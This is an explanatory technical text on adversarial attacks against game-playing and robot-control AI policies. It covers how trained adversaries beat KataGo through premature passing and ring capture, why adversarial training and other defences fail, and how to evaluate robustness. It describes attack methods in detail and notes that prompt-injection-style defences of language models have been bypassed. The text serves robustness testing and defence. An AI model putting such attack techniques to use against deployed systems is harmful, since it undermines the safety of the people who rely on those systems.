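The adversary won by making KataGo pass too early. A game ends when both players pass in a row, and the rules used in these games count an empty area for a player only if the opponent has no stones in it. The adversary secured one corner and scattered weak stones across the rest of the board. KataGo could have captured these stones but passed instead, and the adversary then passed too. The adversary scored its corner, and neither player scored the much larger area around the scattered stones.

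In these positions, after KataGo's last move, its network estimated a better than 99.5% chance of winning and predicted an average lead of about 135 points. KataGo was in fact one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's network predicted the results accurately, so a neural network could learn to evaluate these positions.

Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting, so KataGo would win. Some observers suspected that KataGo had passed because it was following this human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its features for human play, and that KataGo had trained on these rules and received them as an input. KataGo therefore did blunder under the rules it was playing by, but the blunder has little bearing on its performance in normal use, and a small amount of search prevents it. Using the version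 of its search that needs less compute, the adversary won only 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits per move, and it could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 visits.

The researchers next patched KataGo by hand so that it could not pass until passing could no longer change the result. The patched program was about as strong as the original, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

The patch also introduced a weakness. In some positions, two opposing groups share a few empty points, and whoever plays there first loses stones. The right move is to pass, which the patch often prohibited. One adversary learned to create such positions and beat the patched program consistently, but it lost to the original.

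### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues repeated the whole attack on the patched program, using a new curriculum of 28 stages. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network playing without search, the researchers raised the program's search in steps from 2 to 131,072 visits per move. The table shows how the final adversary performed with 600 visits of its own.

| Version of KataGo | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
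|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary's 72% win rate at this level of search comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. If the players take each colour equally often, two perfect players would each win half the games, so a 72% win rate would put KataGo's exploitability at 22 percentage points or more.

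This adversary took much more computing to train than the first. It used about 14% as much as KataGo's own training had, even though it played less than 2% as many games, because games against a searching opponent are slow. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, had already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

The adversary first builds a small group inside an area that KataGo controls, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the ring's liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring, but it plays elsewhere. Its network typically predicts victory with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, and that confidence often drops only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring.

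More search helps KataGo avoid some of these losses, but not all of them. The researchers picked ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits per move, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, and returned to the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten. In five similar positions from games in which KataGo had used a million visits, it chose a losing move even with a billion. The adversary had adapted to its opponents' search during training. Against KataGo with 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 moves against a weaker search, so KataGo had to search further ahead to find the capture.

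### An opponent that beginners can beat

The opponent that wins 97% of its games against a superhuman program is a weak Go player overall. A Go novice on the team beat both adversaries. Wang and colleagues also let the public play the ring-capturing adversary on a Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and received a beginner's ranking. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human under normal conditions, and beginners beat the adversary. This is a rock-paper-scissors cycle among players of very different strength, which should have disappeared at the top level of a game like Go.

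However, the adversary's search always modeled its opponent as KataGo, so it predicted the wrong moves for human players. The researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since the adversary also did badly against some older versions of KataGo.

Strong human players can use the strategy without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a very strong amateur, learned it from the adversary's games. He won 14 of 15 games against the highest-ranked KataGo program on the same server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He later beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since beaten several more Go programs in the same way.

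Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even these low rates are significant because both programs are stronger than any human. In a discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 blog post about the attack, a member of Wang's team calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the best 250 in the world. The adversary loses to weak amateurs, so its wins must come from a flaw that the programs share.

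Readers of the post disagreed about whether a human had really beaten KataGo, since a computer had found the strategy using a large amount of computation. The post's author compared the human to a chess player who uses a computer to prepare for a match and then has to apply what it found at the board. The strategy is simple enough for a person to learn and works in many different games, so the adversary had found a general weakness, which matters much more to a tester than one losing sequence of moves.

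### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in the same discussion. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer every point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a large group, it must pass partial counts from stone to stone over many layers. For example, a stone might receive a count of three liberties from its eastern neighbour, add one of its own and pass four to the west.

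This works if the group branches like a tree, because each partial count reaches any given stone by only one route. In a ring, the counts can travel all the way round, and unless the network keeps track of where each one started, it adds the same liberties again. A ring with 5 liberties might then appear to have 10 or 15, and a group with that many would be in no immediate danger.

A correct method would be harder to learn and would take up more of the network, and KataGo's training did little to favor it. Wu estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, and the simpler method gives the right answer in all the others.

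The post had questioned whether this could be the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supported his explanation, since KataGo fails specifically when there is a large ring. In many of the positions it misjudged, he could correct the evaluation by editing the board to break the ring, even if the inner group remained surrounded. He was more than 70% confident that the network's design and the shortage of examples were the main cause, though not of every detail. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that changing a single stone to break a ring sharply changed the activity in a few places in one layer of the network, but hardly changed the layer before it.

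Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third independent program, MiniGo, on such positions by hand, and all three made the same error. They all combine convolutional networks with similar self-play training, so the tests don't show whether the networks or the training is responsible. Another commenter argued that both could be. Suppose a network can't recognise rings in general but can learn to avoid them in one corner of the board. If an opponent exploits the top left corner, the network learns to avoid rings there. When the opponent moves to the top right, the network learns to avoid rings in that corner but forgets to avoid them in the top left, and this can continue around the board indefinitely. Nobody has shown that KataGo's training went through such a cycle, but a network with this limitation would make cycles more likely. KataGo's later training included ring positions, but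 a retrained adversary could still beat the resulting networks.

### Evidence from other programs

Around the same time, Timbers and colleagues used a similar method to train a Go opponent that beat a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Like the opponent trained against KataGo, it used the victim's network in its search and trained against gradually stronger versions of the victim. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90% of games when the victim played without search and 65% when the victim used 800 visits per move.

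The 65% is harder to interpret than the results against KataGo, because the copy is private and has never played humans. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength indirectly, using other programs that had played both the copy and humans. Depending on the program used for comparison, the estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly better than the best human. The experiment makes it less likely that the problem is specific to KataGo, but by itself it doesn't show that a clearly superhuman program is exploitable.

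The results also don't show which programs are more robust. Each win rate is only a lower bound on how often the victim can be beaten, and it depends on the attack as well as the victim. The researchers used different amounts of training and different levels of search. AlphaZero may be less exploitable than KataGo at a similar level of search, or an attack trained for longer might have beaten it just as often.

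Poker programs differ because their developers have long aimed explicitly for a Nash equilibrium, since a predictable player gives away information about its cards. These programs could still lose far more to local best response than they would by folding every hand. Developers typically make no-limit poker manageable by grouping similar hands and allowing only a few bet sizes, and an equilibrium of this simplified game can be highly exploitable in the real one.

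Public matches also show the gap between average and worst-case play. In 2019 OpenAI let anyone on the internet play against OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2. The program won more than 99% of the games, but a few teams beat it more than once. A high overall win rate mostly reflects games against opponents who have not found a weakness. If one team in 500 knew a strategy that always won, and every team played equally often, the program would still win up to 99.8% of its games.

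Human opponents can search for weaknesses too, but KataGo's history suggests they can miss a serious one for years. Professionals and enthusiasts had practiced with the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the ring weakness before a trained adversary found it.

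## What happens when a policy is trained on the failures found

After the attack on KataGo became known, its developer added ring positions to the program's training. This is adversarial training, in which a policy trains on the disturbances or opponents that an adversary has found. It usually stops the attack that the policy trains on, but its success against the next attack varies widely. A tester therefore has to train another adversary against the improved policy.

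Let f(θ, w) be the probability that a policy with parameters θ fails under the disturbance w. Ordinary training tries to make the average of f small. Adversarial training tries to solve a minimax problem,

min over θ of [ max over w in W of f(θ, w) ],

where W is the disturbance set. The inner maximum is the adversary's search, and the outer minimum is the policy's training. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large neural network, so researchers approximate it with a loop:

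1. Hold the policy fixed and train an adversary to make it fail.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and train the policy on a mixture of attacked and ordinary rollouts.
3. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

A failed attack does not prove that the policy is safe throughout W, because a real search misses some failures. The loop could stop at the first failed attack if step 1 always found the worst disturbance in W. A developer who stops after step 2 knows even less, because the adversary that the policy now withstands learned to beat an earlier version of it.

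### How the loop can go wrong

Suppose a robot falls when pushed from the left just as its right foot lands. After retraining, it might keep its balance under any push of that strength, or only under a push from that side at that moment. It would withstand the old adversary in both cases, so a new attack is needed to find out whether the policy has learned to handle the whole class of failures or only the one it was trained on.

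The adversary can also get stuck on a poor tactic that no small change improves, if it rarely makes the policy fail and so has few successes to learn from. The policy then appears robust and learns almost nothing from the next round of training.

As in self-play, the policy and the adversary can also cycle. A robot that learns to brace against pushes from the right may forget how to handle pushes from the left. The next adversary then exploits that weakness, yet every round looks like progress. Researchers can detect a cycle by testing each version of the policy against all the earlier adversaries, and they can often prevent one by keeping old attacks in the training data.

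Finally, the policy can become overcautious. Suppose a robot's normal gait earns full reward in ordinary rollouts and nothing under attack, while a cautious gait withstands the attack but always earns a fraction c less than full reward. If the adversary attacks a share q of the training rollouts, the normal gait earns 1 − q on average and the cautious one earns 1 − c. Training therefore favours the cautious gait whenever c is smaller than q. Shi and colleagues set q at 5% for their walking robot, so complete protection could in effect reduce the ordinary reward by at most 5%. At q = 50%, training could produce a gait that earns little more than half the full reward in normal use. But with a low q, the policy also keeps any weakness whose repair would reduce the reward by a fraction larger than q.

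### Three defences of KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report the most thorough test of adversarial training in a game in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They expected Go to be a favourable case because the programs are far stronger than people, an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, and even a novice can quickly learn to counter the ring attack. They wanted a program that makes no mistakes a human could easily correct, and that no adversary can learn to beat reliably with only a little training.

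The researchers examined three defences: starting some of KataGo's training games from ring positions, alternating attack and defence for nine rounds, and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Each defended program won all or nearly all of its games against Wang and colleagues' original adversary. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each program using the same attack method. The table shows the results, with the adversary always using 600 visits per move.

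| Defended program | New adversary's strategy | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring (last adversary in the series) | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
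| Nine rounds | Ring (separately trained adversary) | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the training that an adversary inherited from earlier ones. For the nine-round defence, it also counts the earlier adversaries' training as part of the program's training, since the defence needed those adversaries. All these shares are upper limits on what an attack requires, because a more efficient method might succeed with less.

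### Starting games from ring positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of the program's self-play games to start from hand-written ring positions. He later added other configurations that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo plays these games to the end, so its network can learn from the result which side was really winning.

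The original adversary stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues resumed its training against a KataGo network from May 2023. The adversary then won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Extra training raised its win rate much more slowly than it had against the undefended program, so the new positions had made KataGo harder to attack but did not remove the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues attacked networks that had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long. They started one attack from an early version of Wang's adversary that had not yet learned to capture rings. It developed a different strategy, which depends on the superko rule, a ban on recreating an earlier board position. The adversary arranges its stones so that KataGo makes a needless move, which lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but cannot, because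 that would recreate an earlier position. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had been effectively lost survives.

KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. A human would not offer the two stones. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the ring training did not cause the weakness. An adversary that started out capturing rings might never have found it. The attack works well at 512 visits, eight times the 64 at which the researchers consider this network superhuman, but it weakens faster than the ring attacks as KataGo searches more.

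In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and from a new ring attack to the training, which largely stopped both attacks. The gift adversary had won 91% of its games against the December network, but it lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits dropped from 65% to 3%.

The researchers next trained an adversary against the May network. It learned to build larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its training started from an existing adversary and took 293 days of computing on a single graphics processor, less than 1% of the computing used to train KataGo's network. A human player can defend in the same way as before, by capturing the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring.

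### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues started from the undefended KataGo and the original adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo until its win rate against the latest adversary levelled off, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

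At 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on, though it rarely reached 100%. The nine rounds of defence took 282 days of computing on one processor, while the nine rounds of attack took 5,114, or 18 times as many. This limits the method, since every new variety of attack that the policy could learn from takes a lot of computing to produce.

With at least 16 visits per move, each version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest one, so the two sides did not cycle back to earlier strategies. This was partly luck, because the researchers had given KataGo a large store of past games to train on, and the games from every earlier round happened to stay in it.

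The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly once KataGo used 16 or more visits. If the experiment had ended after round eight, the defence would have looked successful. But the adversary from round nine beat every version of KataGo, including the ones that had seemed robust, so the earlier adversaries had probably failed to find good attacks. Training can easily produce a weak adversary. In round four, the adversary won only about 3% to 5% of its games when it had to face the new KataGo at 64 visits straight away, and it improved after the researchers restarted it against an opponent with only four visits.

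KataGo's main problem was that it learned to counter particular versions of the attack rather than the general pattern. Every adversary in the series captured rings, but the rings' size, location and inner group varied. One adversary built a very large inner group, others built a small one, and the last tended to build a compact diamond of stones. To a person these are minor variations on one trick, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur could defend against them practically every time. KataGo had trained against the original attack and eight rounds of variations, and it still lost to the next one.

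The researchers also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. These won 81% and 91% of their games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore made extra search a far better defence against some ring attacks than before. It was less effective against the last adversary in the series, which won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

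### A transformer in place of the convolutional network

Wu had attributed the weakness partly to convolutional networks, which pass information only between neighbouring points and so may miscount the liberties of a ring. A single transformer layer can pass information between any two parts of the board. If convolution were the whole cause, a Go program built on a transformer should not misjudge rings.

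Tseng and colleagues trained such a program from scratch, using only games it played against itself. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it searches 32,768 positions per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary had never played against it, but still won 2.5% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games when the program searched 65,536.

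The adversary's total training took nearly five times as much computing as the transformer's, and the additional training alone took about 73% as much. But the transformer had trained for only 563 processor-days, compared with more than 21,000 for the undefended KataGo. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much computing it would take to attack a transformer trained as much as KataGo. It does show that a Go program without a convolutional network can have the weakness.

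The researchers now suspect that the cause is self-play, which rarely reaches unusual positions and so lets a program learn a way of judging groups that fails on ring-shaped ones. Their experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the transformer also learned through self-play. They leave open the possibility that the problem lies in deep learning more generally, or that a much deeper transformer would solve it.

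Network design may still affect how severe the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2024 paper, combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network, which reduced the success rate of Wang and colleagues' existing adversary from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, KataGo's own ring training had reduced that adversary's success even further, and that improvement didn't carry over to new adversaries.

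### KataGo's newer networks

In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Ring fights can differ in the number of liberties on each side, whether the two groups share them, the size of the enclosed spaces and how many groups take part. Even with many examples, the training data will lack some combination of these features, and the network may fail on it. Wu observed that people can often understand the principle from a few examples.

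According to its project site, KataGo introduced a larger type of network in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack, and began using a still larger one for self-play in April 2026. KataGo has also released transformer networks that make fewer mistakes in complicated fights, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. These announcements concern playing strength and include no tests against trained adversaries. Given the earlier results, the newer networks probably handle the known rings well, but there is little reason to assume that a new adversary would fail against them.

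### What robustness costs in ordinary use

After nine rounds of defence, KataGo was weaker at normal Go. The undefended program beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength when they chose to play 18% of the training games against adversaries. Wu used a far smaller share of special games, and KataGo kept getting stronger while it learned about rings.

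A perfect Go player would win normal games and also defeat every adversary, so this trade-off must come from the training and not from Go itself. The cause might be, for example, that a network of limited size has to learn more things, or that KataGo learns little about good play from games against a bad opponent. With more training, KataGo might recover the lost strength.

For physical systems, the trade-off can be unavoidable. In the control example, no controller could have been best against both random and aligned pushes. A robot that is always braced for a hard push has to use effort guarding against something that rarely happens. The loss in ordinary performance can still be small in practice. Shi and colleagues' robot followed its commanded speed almost as accurately after adversarial training as before.

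### Video games and robots

Adversarial training has a better record in these fields, though the evidence is thinner. Pinto and colleagues introduced an early version for robots in 2017. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe it as a two-player zero-sum game in which the robot trains against a learned attacker to cope with both attacks and changes in its environment. Coping with a changed environment does not show that the robot can withstand an adversary trained against it after its own training has ended.

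Liang and colleagues train policies to withstand false observations without using an adversary at all. Their method first calculates which actions a false observation could cause. To do this, it works through the policy's network layer by layer and finds upper and lower limits on the output for all the observations that the attacker could present. It then estimates the worst-case value Q of taking action a in state s from the equation

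Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ min Q(s′, a′) ],

where R is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state, and the minimum covers every action a′ that a false observation in s′ could cause. This resembles the adversary's Bellman equation from the section on robots, but the search over false observations has become a search over the actions they lead to. The policy then learns to choose actions with both a high ordinary value and a high worst-case value. A robot on a path with a dangerous edge would learn to walk down the middle, where one wrong step does no harm.

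The calculated limits are wider than the true range of actions, which makes the estimate pessimistic. But a neural network learns the values of Q from examples, so the result is not a proof. Liang and colleagues therefore attacked their finished policies, and several rival ones, with adversaries including PA-AD, which combines a trained director with the victim's gradients. The table gives average scores in the Atari game BankHeist when an attack could change each pixel by up to 3/255 of its range.

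| How the policy trained | No attack | Gradient attack | Trained adversary (PA-AD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,308 | 0 | 102 |
| To act similarly on similar pictures (SA-DQN) | 1,245 | 1,176 | 489 |
| On calculated robustness limits (RADIAL-DQN) | 1,178 | 1,176 | 508 |
| Worst-case-aware training (WocaR-DQN) | 1,220 | 1,214 | 754 |

Tested only against the gradient attack, all three defences look nearly perfect, as each loses less than 6% of its score. The trained adversary, PA-AD, reduces their scores by 38% to 61%. Worst-case-aware training gives the best protection but lowers the ordinary score by about 7%. The policy wasn't trained against PA-AD, so it can't simply have memorised a defence against it. A stronger adversary might still lower the score further, since the success of such attacks depends heavily on their settings.

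On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, the same method earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack than a method that alternates between training the policy and training an adversary, and it needed about half as much training data. The policy from the alternating method had learned to hop on one leg, while the worst-case-aware policy lowered its body. Liang and colleagues suggest that the hopping may be a sign of overfitting to one attacker, although an odd gait alone doesn't prove it.

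Work on humanoid robots has raised the related problem of how often to attack during training. According to the calculation with two gaits, an adversary that attacks sparingly, like the one in *Keep on Going*, should make training less likely to produce a stiff, cautious gait. It is encouraging if such a robot later withstands pushes from a person, but a quick manual test can easily miss a weakness.

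In games, developers can train against a whole population of opponents. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league. Some members were exploiters, which trained only to beat the main players, while older players stayed in the league as opponents. This addresses two of the loop's problems, because exploiters look for weaknesses that self-play would miss, and a player that forgets how to beat older opponents loses to them in training. Tseng and colleagues call such populations promising for Go. AlphaStar reached the game's grandmaster rank in matches against people. This shows strong average performance, but not how the finished program would do against a new exploiter given time to train against it.

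### Why some disturbance sets may be easier to cover

The four-legged robot withstood a second adversary, and worst-case-aware policies kept much of their score under attack, but each defended version of KataGo lost to the next adversary. One hypothesis is that a narrow set of disturbances is easier to cover in training than everything an opponent might do.

When the limit is a force of 15 newtons or an error of a few degrees, a single improvement can help against every disturbance within that limit. A lower body or a faster correction makes the robot more stable under many different pushes, including ones it has never experienced. Similar pushes also tend to have similar effects, so practice with one prepares the robot for others like it. In Go, however, one extra liberty can decide which of two groups survives. If ring fights differed in just eight features with four possibilities each,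 there would be 65,536 kinds, and a network that hasn't learned the general principle might have to learn many of them separately.

A walking robot also recovers from most disturbances within a few steps, so an adversary has only a short time to build an attack. Stones in Go stay in place until someone captures them, so an opponent can prepare a trap over dozens of moves.

The simulated runner that Gleave and colleagues tried to repair fits this explanation. It was also a robot, but its opponent could move its whole body freely, and the repairs did not hold. Shi and colleagues' simpler robot also fell again once they widened the set of disturbances.

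The comparison is far from equal, however, because the Go adversaries trained for hundreds or thousands of processor-days, and a search on that scale might also have made the robot fall. A better test would widen a robot's disturbance set in stages, retrain the robot each time, and record how much computing a new adversary needs to make it fall. If the hypothesis is right, the adversary's computing should shrink relative to the computing used for the defence as the set grows.

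## What it means when a search finds no failure

When Shi and colleagues trained a new adversary against their improved walking robot, the adversary could not make it fall. Either the policy withstands every disturbance within the allowed limits, or the adversary missed one that would make it fail. More rollouts against the same adversary can't show which is true. In an ordinary test, the measured failure rate can be too high or too low, and the error shrinks with more runs. An attack can only underestimate the worst-case damage, because no adversary can do more damage than the worst disturbance within the limits.

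Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the difference obscurity:

obscurity = damage from the worst disturbance − damage from the attack.

A defence that makes an attack less damaging may have removed failures, or it may only have made them harder for that attack to find.

### How an attack misses a weakness

Many attacks follow a gradient, and some defences leave no useful gradient to follow. Suppose a program rounds each pixel's brightness, which ranges from 0 to 255, to the nearest multiple of 16 before a network receives the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Yet a change of 8 in the right direction always makes the pixel round to a different multiple of 16.

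Uesato and colleagues therefore tested defences of image classifiers with an attack that needs no gradient. It takes two copies of a picture, adds a random pattern to one and subtracts the same pattern from the other, then compares the network's scores for the two. After many patterns, the differences indicate roughly which way of changing the picture does the most harm. The table compares the accuracy of four defended classifiers under the kind of attack their developers had used and under the stronger attacks.

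| Defence | Original kind of attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 75% | under 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser (ImageNet) | 75% | 0% |
| Random changes to the picture (ImageNet) | 36% | under 1% |
| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 47% | just under 47% |

Only adversarial training held up, and an even stronger attack might still lower its score.

SA-PPO, a defence for policies, shows a similar drop. It trains a policy to choose similar actions when its observations are similar. On Walker, the simulated two-legged robot, an adversary could change each of the 17 numbers in the observation by up to 0.05. Sun and colleagues reported the average rewards below when they introduced PA-AD, the attack that combines a trained director with the victim's gradients.

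| Attack | Ordinary policy | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,472 | 4,487 |
| Gradient attack that changes the action as much as possible | 2,869 | 3,668 |
| Robust Sarsa | 1,336 | 3,808 |
| SA-RL | 1,086 | 2,908 |
| PA-AD | 804 | 1,042 |

The gradient attack and Robust Sarsa came from the paper that proposed the defence. They reduced the defended policy's reward by at most 18%, while PA-AD reduced it by 77% within the same limits. The defended policy earned almost three times as much as the ordinary one under Robust Sarsa, but only 30% more under PA-AD.

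A search can miss a weakness if it uses too little computing. In the Atari game RoadRunner, PA-AD reduced an undefended policy's score from 46,278 to 0. As in Pong, SA-RL did much worse with the same number of training steps, reducing the score only to 43,615.

An adversary can also settle on a poor tactic, or never succeed often enough to learn a good one. Zheng and colleagues studied a version of the Walker task in which the robot is rewarded only for crossing a distant line. The robot scored 0.95 without an attack, and an adversary trained with SA-RL lowered this only to 0.85 after 5 million steps. An adversary given a bonus for keeping the robot near its starting state lowered the score to −0.04 after half a million steps. But on a similar task with the HalfCheetah robot, the same bonus left the score at 0.98, so a tester who tried only that bonus would have judged the robot safe. A different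 bonus, for reaching states that earlier versions of the adversary had rarely visited, lowered the HalfCheetah score to 0.04 but the Walker score only to 0.63.

The wrong reward can have the same effect, as when Shi and colleagues' adversary kept the robot walking badly instead of making it fall. A search also can't find failures that its simulator can't produce, such as a fall caused by slipping when the simulated robot's feet never slip. The disturbance set may also leave out the real danger. Sun and colleagues, who developed the SHIFT attack on camera images, found that changing every pixel by up to 15/255 of its range adds obvious noise but leaves the pedestrians at a crossing where they are. A defence that withstands such noise may still fail when SHIFT erases the pedestrians or shows the car already past the crossing.

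These errors are common. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues write that other researchers quickly show most proposed defences against adversarial examples to be incorrect. Defences of language models have also failed against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

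A failed attack can still be evidence about real attackers, who face many of the same difficulties. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* that attackers often fall short of the worst case because they have to get past protected sensors and because the best attack is hard to learn. If a well-equipped team with full access to a policy fails to break it, an outsider with less computing power and no access will probably fail too. This reasoning is weaker when the outsider has a better method, and it doesn't apply to failures that need no attacker.

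### What a useful negative result reports

A report that an attack on a policy found no failure is nearly meaningless unless it also states which disturbances the adversary could use and what access it had to the policy. A policy trained with SA-PPO kept 65% of its reward under the SA-RL attack, which only requires running the policy, but only 23% under the PA-AD attack, which requires access to the network itself. The 65% figure may be the relevant one for a company that keeps its network secret, provided nobody steals or copies the network.

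The report should also show how the attack's success rate changed with the amount of computing used. If an adversary makes the robot fall in 1% of rollouts after ten hours of training, 4% after a hundred and 15% after a thousand, the attack was still improving when the search stopped. A success rate that stays at zero is more reassuring, but the adversary may never have had a success to learn from.

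Repeating the search from independent starts helps to distinguish a robust policy from an unlucky search. Suppose each training run has a 20% chance of finding a certain weakness. Ten runs will all miss it 11% of the time, and fourteen will all miss it 4% of the time. In a 2021 study, Zhang and colleagues attacked each policy with hundreds of adversaries and reported the policy's lowest reward. They also trained 21 policies with each method and reported the one with median robustness, because a single policy might have been unusually strong or weak. But repeated runs don't help if they all use the same unsuitable reward or the same useless gradient.

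To check for such shared faults, a tester can plant a weakness. For example, an engineer trains a copy of the policy to fall after a particular sequence of pushes and gives it to the attack team without revealing the sequence. Suppose that before the search, the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the real policy has a weakness of this kind. If the search finds nine out of ten planted weaknesses but nothing in the real policy, that probability falls to 9%. If it finds only three out of ten, the probability falls to 41%, so the failed search provides little evidence.

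The planted weaknesses must be about as hard to find as real ones. An undefended policy is usually too easy a test. On Walker, Robust Sarsa cut the ordinary policy's reward by 70%, but it missed most of the possible damage against the defended SA-PPO policy. A better test is to plant the weakness in a policy given the same defensive training as the one being evaluated.

The tester should widen the disturbance limits until the attack succeeds, then report the smallest disturbance that caused a failure. If a robot withstands orientation errors of 3° but falls at 3.5°, its margin is small. If the attack still fails when the limits are extremely wide, the attack is probably broken, since a hard enough push will knock over any walking robot.

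### Following every possible state

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no disturbance in a stated set causes failure. Reachability analysis produces one by tracking all the states a machine could be in, step by step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, explains that the exact set of these states is generally too hard to compute for a nonlinear machine with a neural controller. Researchers therefore compute a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set includes no failure, the machine is safe for the steps they calculated.

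Suppose x is a robot's distance in metres to the right of the middle of a path, and

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ.

The push w is at most 0.1 in either direction, and the command u comes from a network with two neurons:

u = 0.5 max(0, −x) − 0.5 max(0, x).

The robot starts within 1 metre of the middle and fails if it is ever more than 2 metres away. The simplest analysis has three steps:

1. Bound the network's outputs. When x is between −1 and 1, each neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1, so u is between −0.5 and 0.5.
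2. Propagate the set of possible positions. Adding the ranges of x, u and w puts the next position between −1.6 and 1.6.
3. Check for failure. The new range stays within 2 metres, so the robot cannot have failed yet. Return to step 1 with this range.

The second round gives a range from −2.5 to 2.5, so the analysis can no longer rule out a failure. But the robot is safe, because its network always halves the distance to the middle, and after one step the robot is at most 0.6 metres away. The analysis adds the ranges as if position and command were independent, so it includes the case where the robot is 1 metre too far right and steers further right, which never happens with this network.

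Keeping track of how u depends on x gives a tighter result. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. With the matching bounds for the other neuron, u lies within 0.25 of −0.5x. The next position is then within 0.35 of 0.5x, so it is at most 0.85 metres from the middle. Splitting the range at zero removes the remaining error, because on each side one neuron is off and the other is exactly linear. The analysis then gives the true limit of 0.6 metres. The table shows each method's upper bound on the distance from the middle.

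| Steps | Separate ranges | Linear bounds | Linear bounds with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3.85 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 69.0 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

An inconclusive proof doesn't mean that the robot is unsafe. This robot can leave the path only if the limit on the pushes exceeds 1 metre per step, but linear bounds without splitting can prove it safe only up to 0.5 metres. Between those limits, no attack can succeed, but this method can't prove that the robot is safe.

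### Why bounds loosen over time

Each step of the analysis starts from a set that is already too large, so the errors can compound. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods that combined separate tools for the network and the machine often had large errors of this kind.

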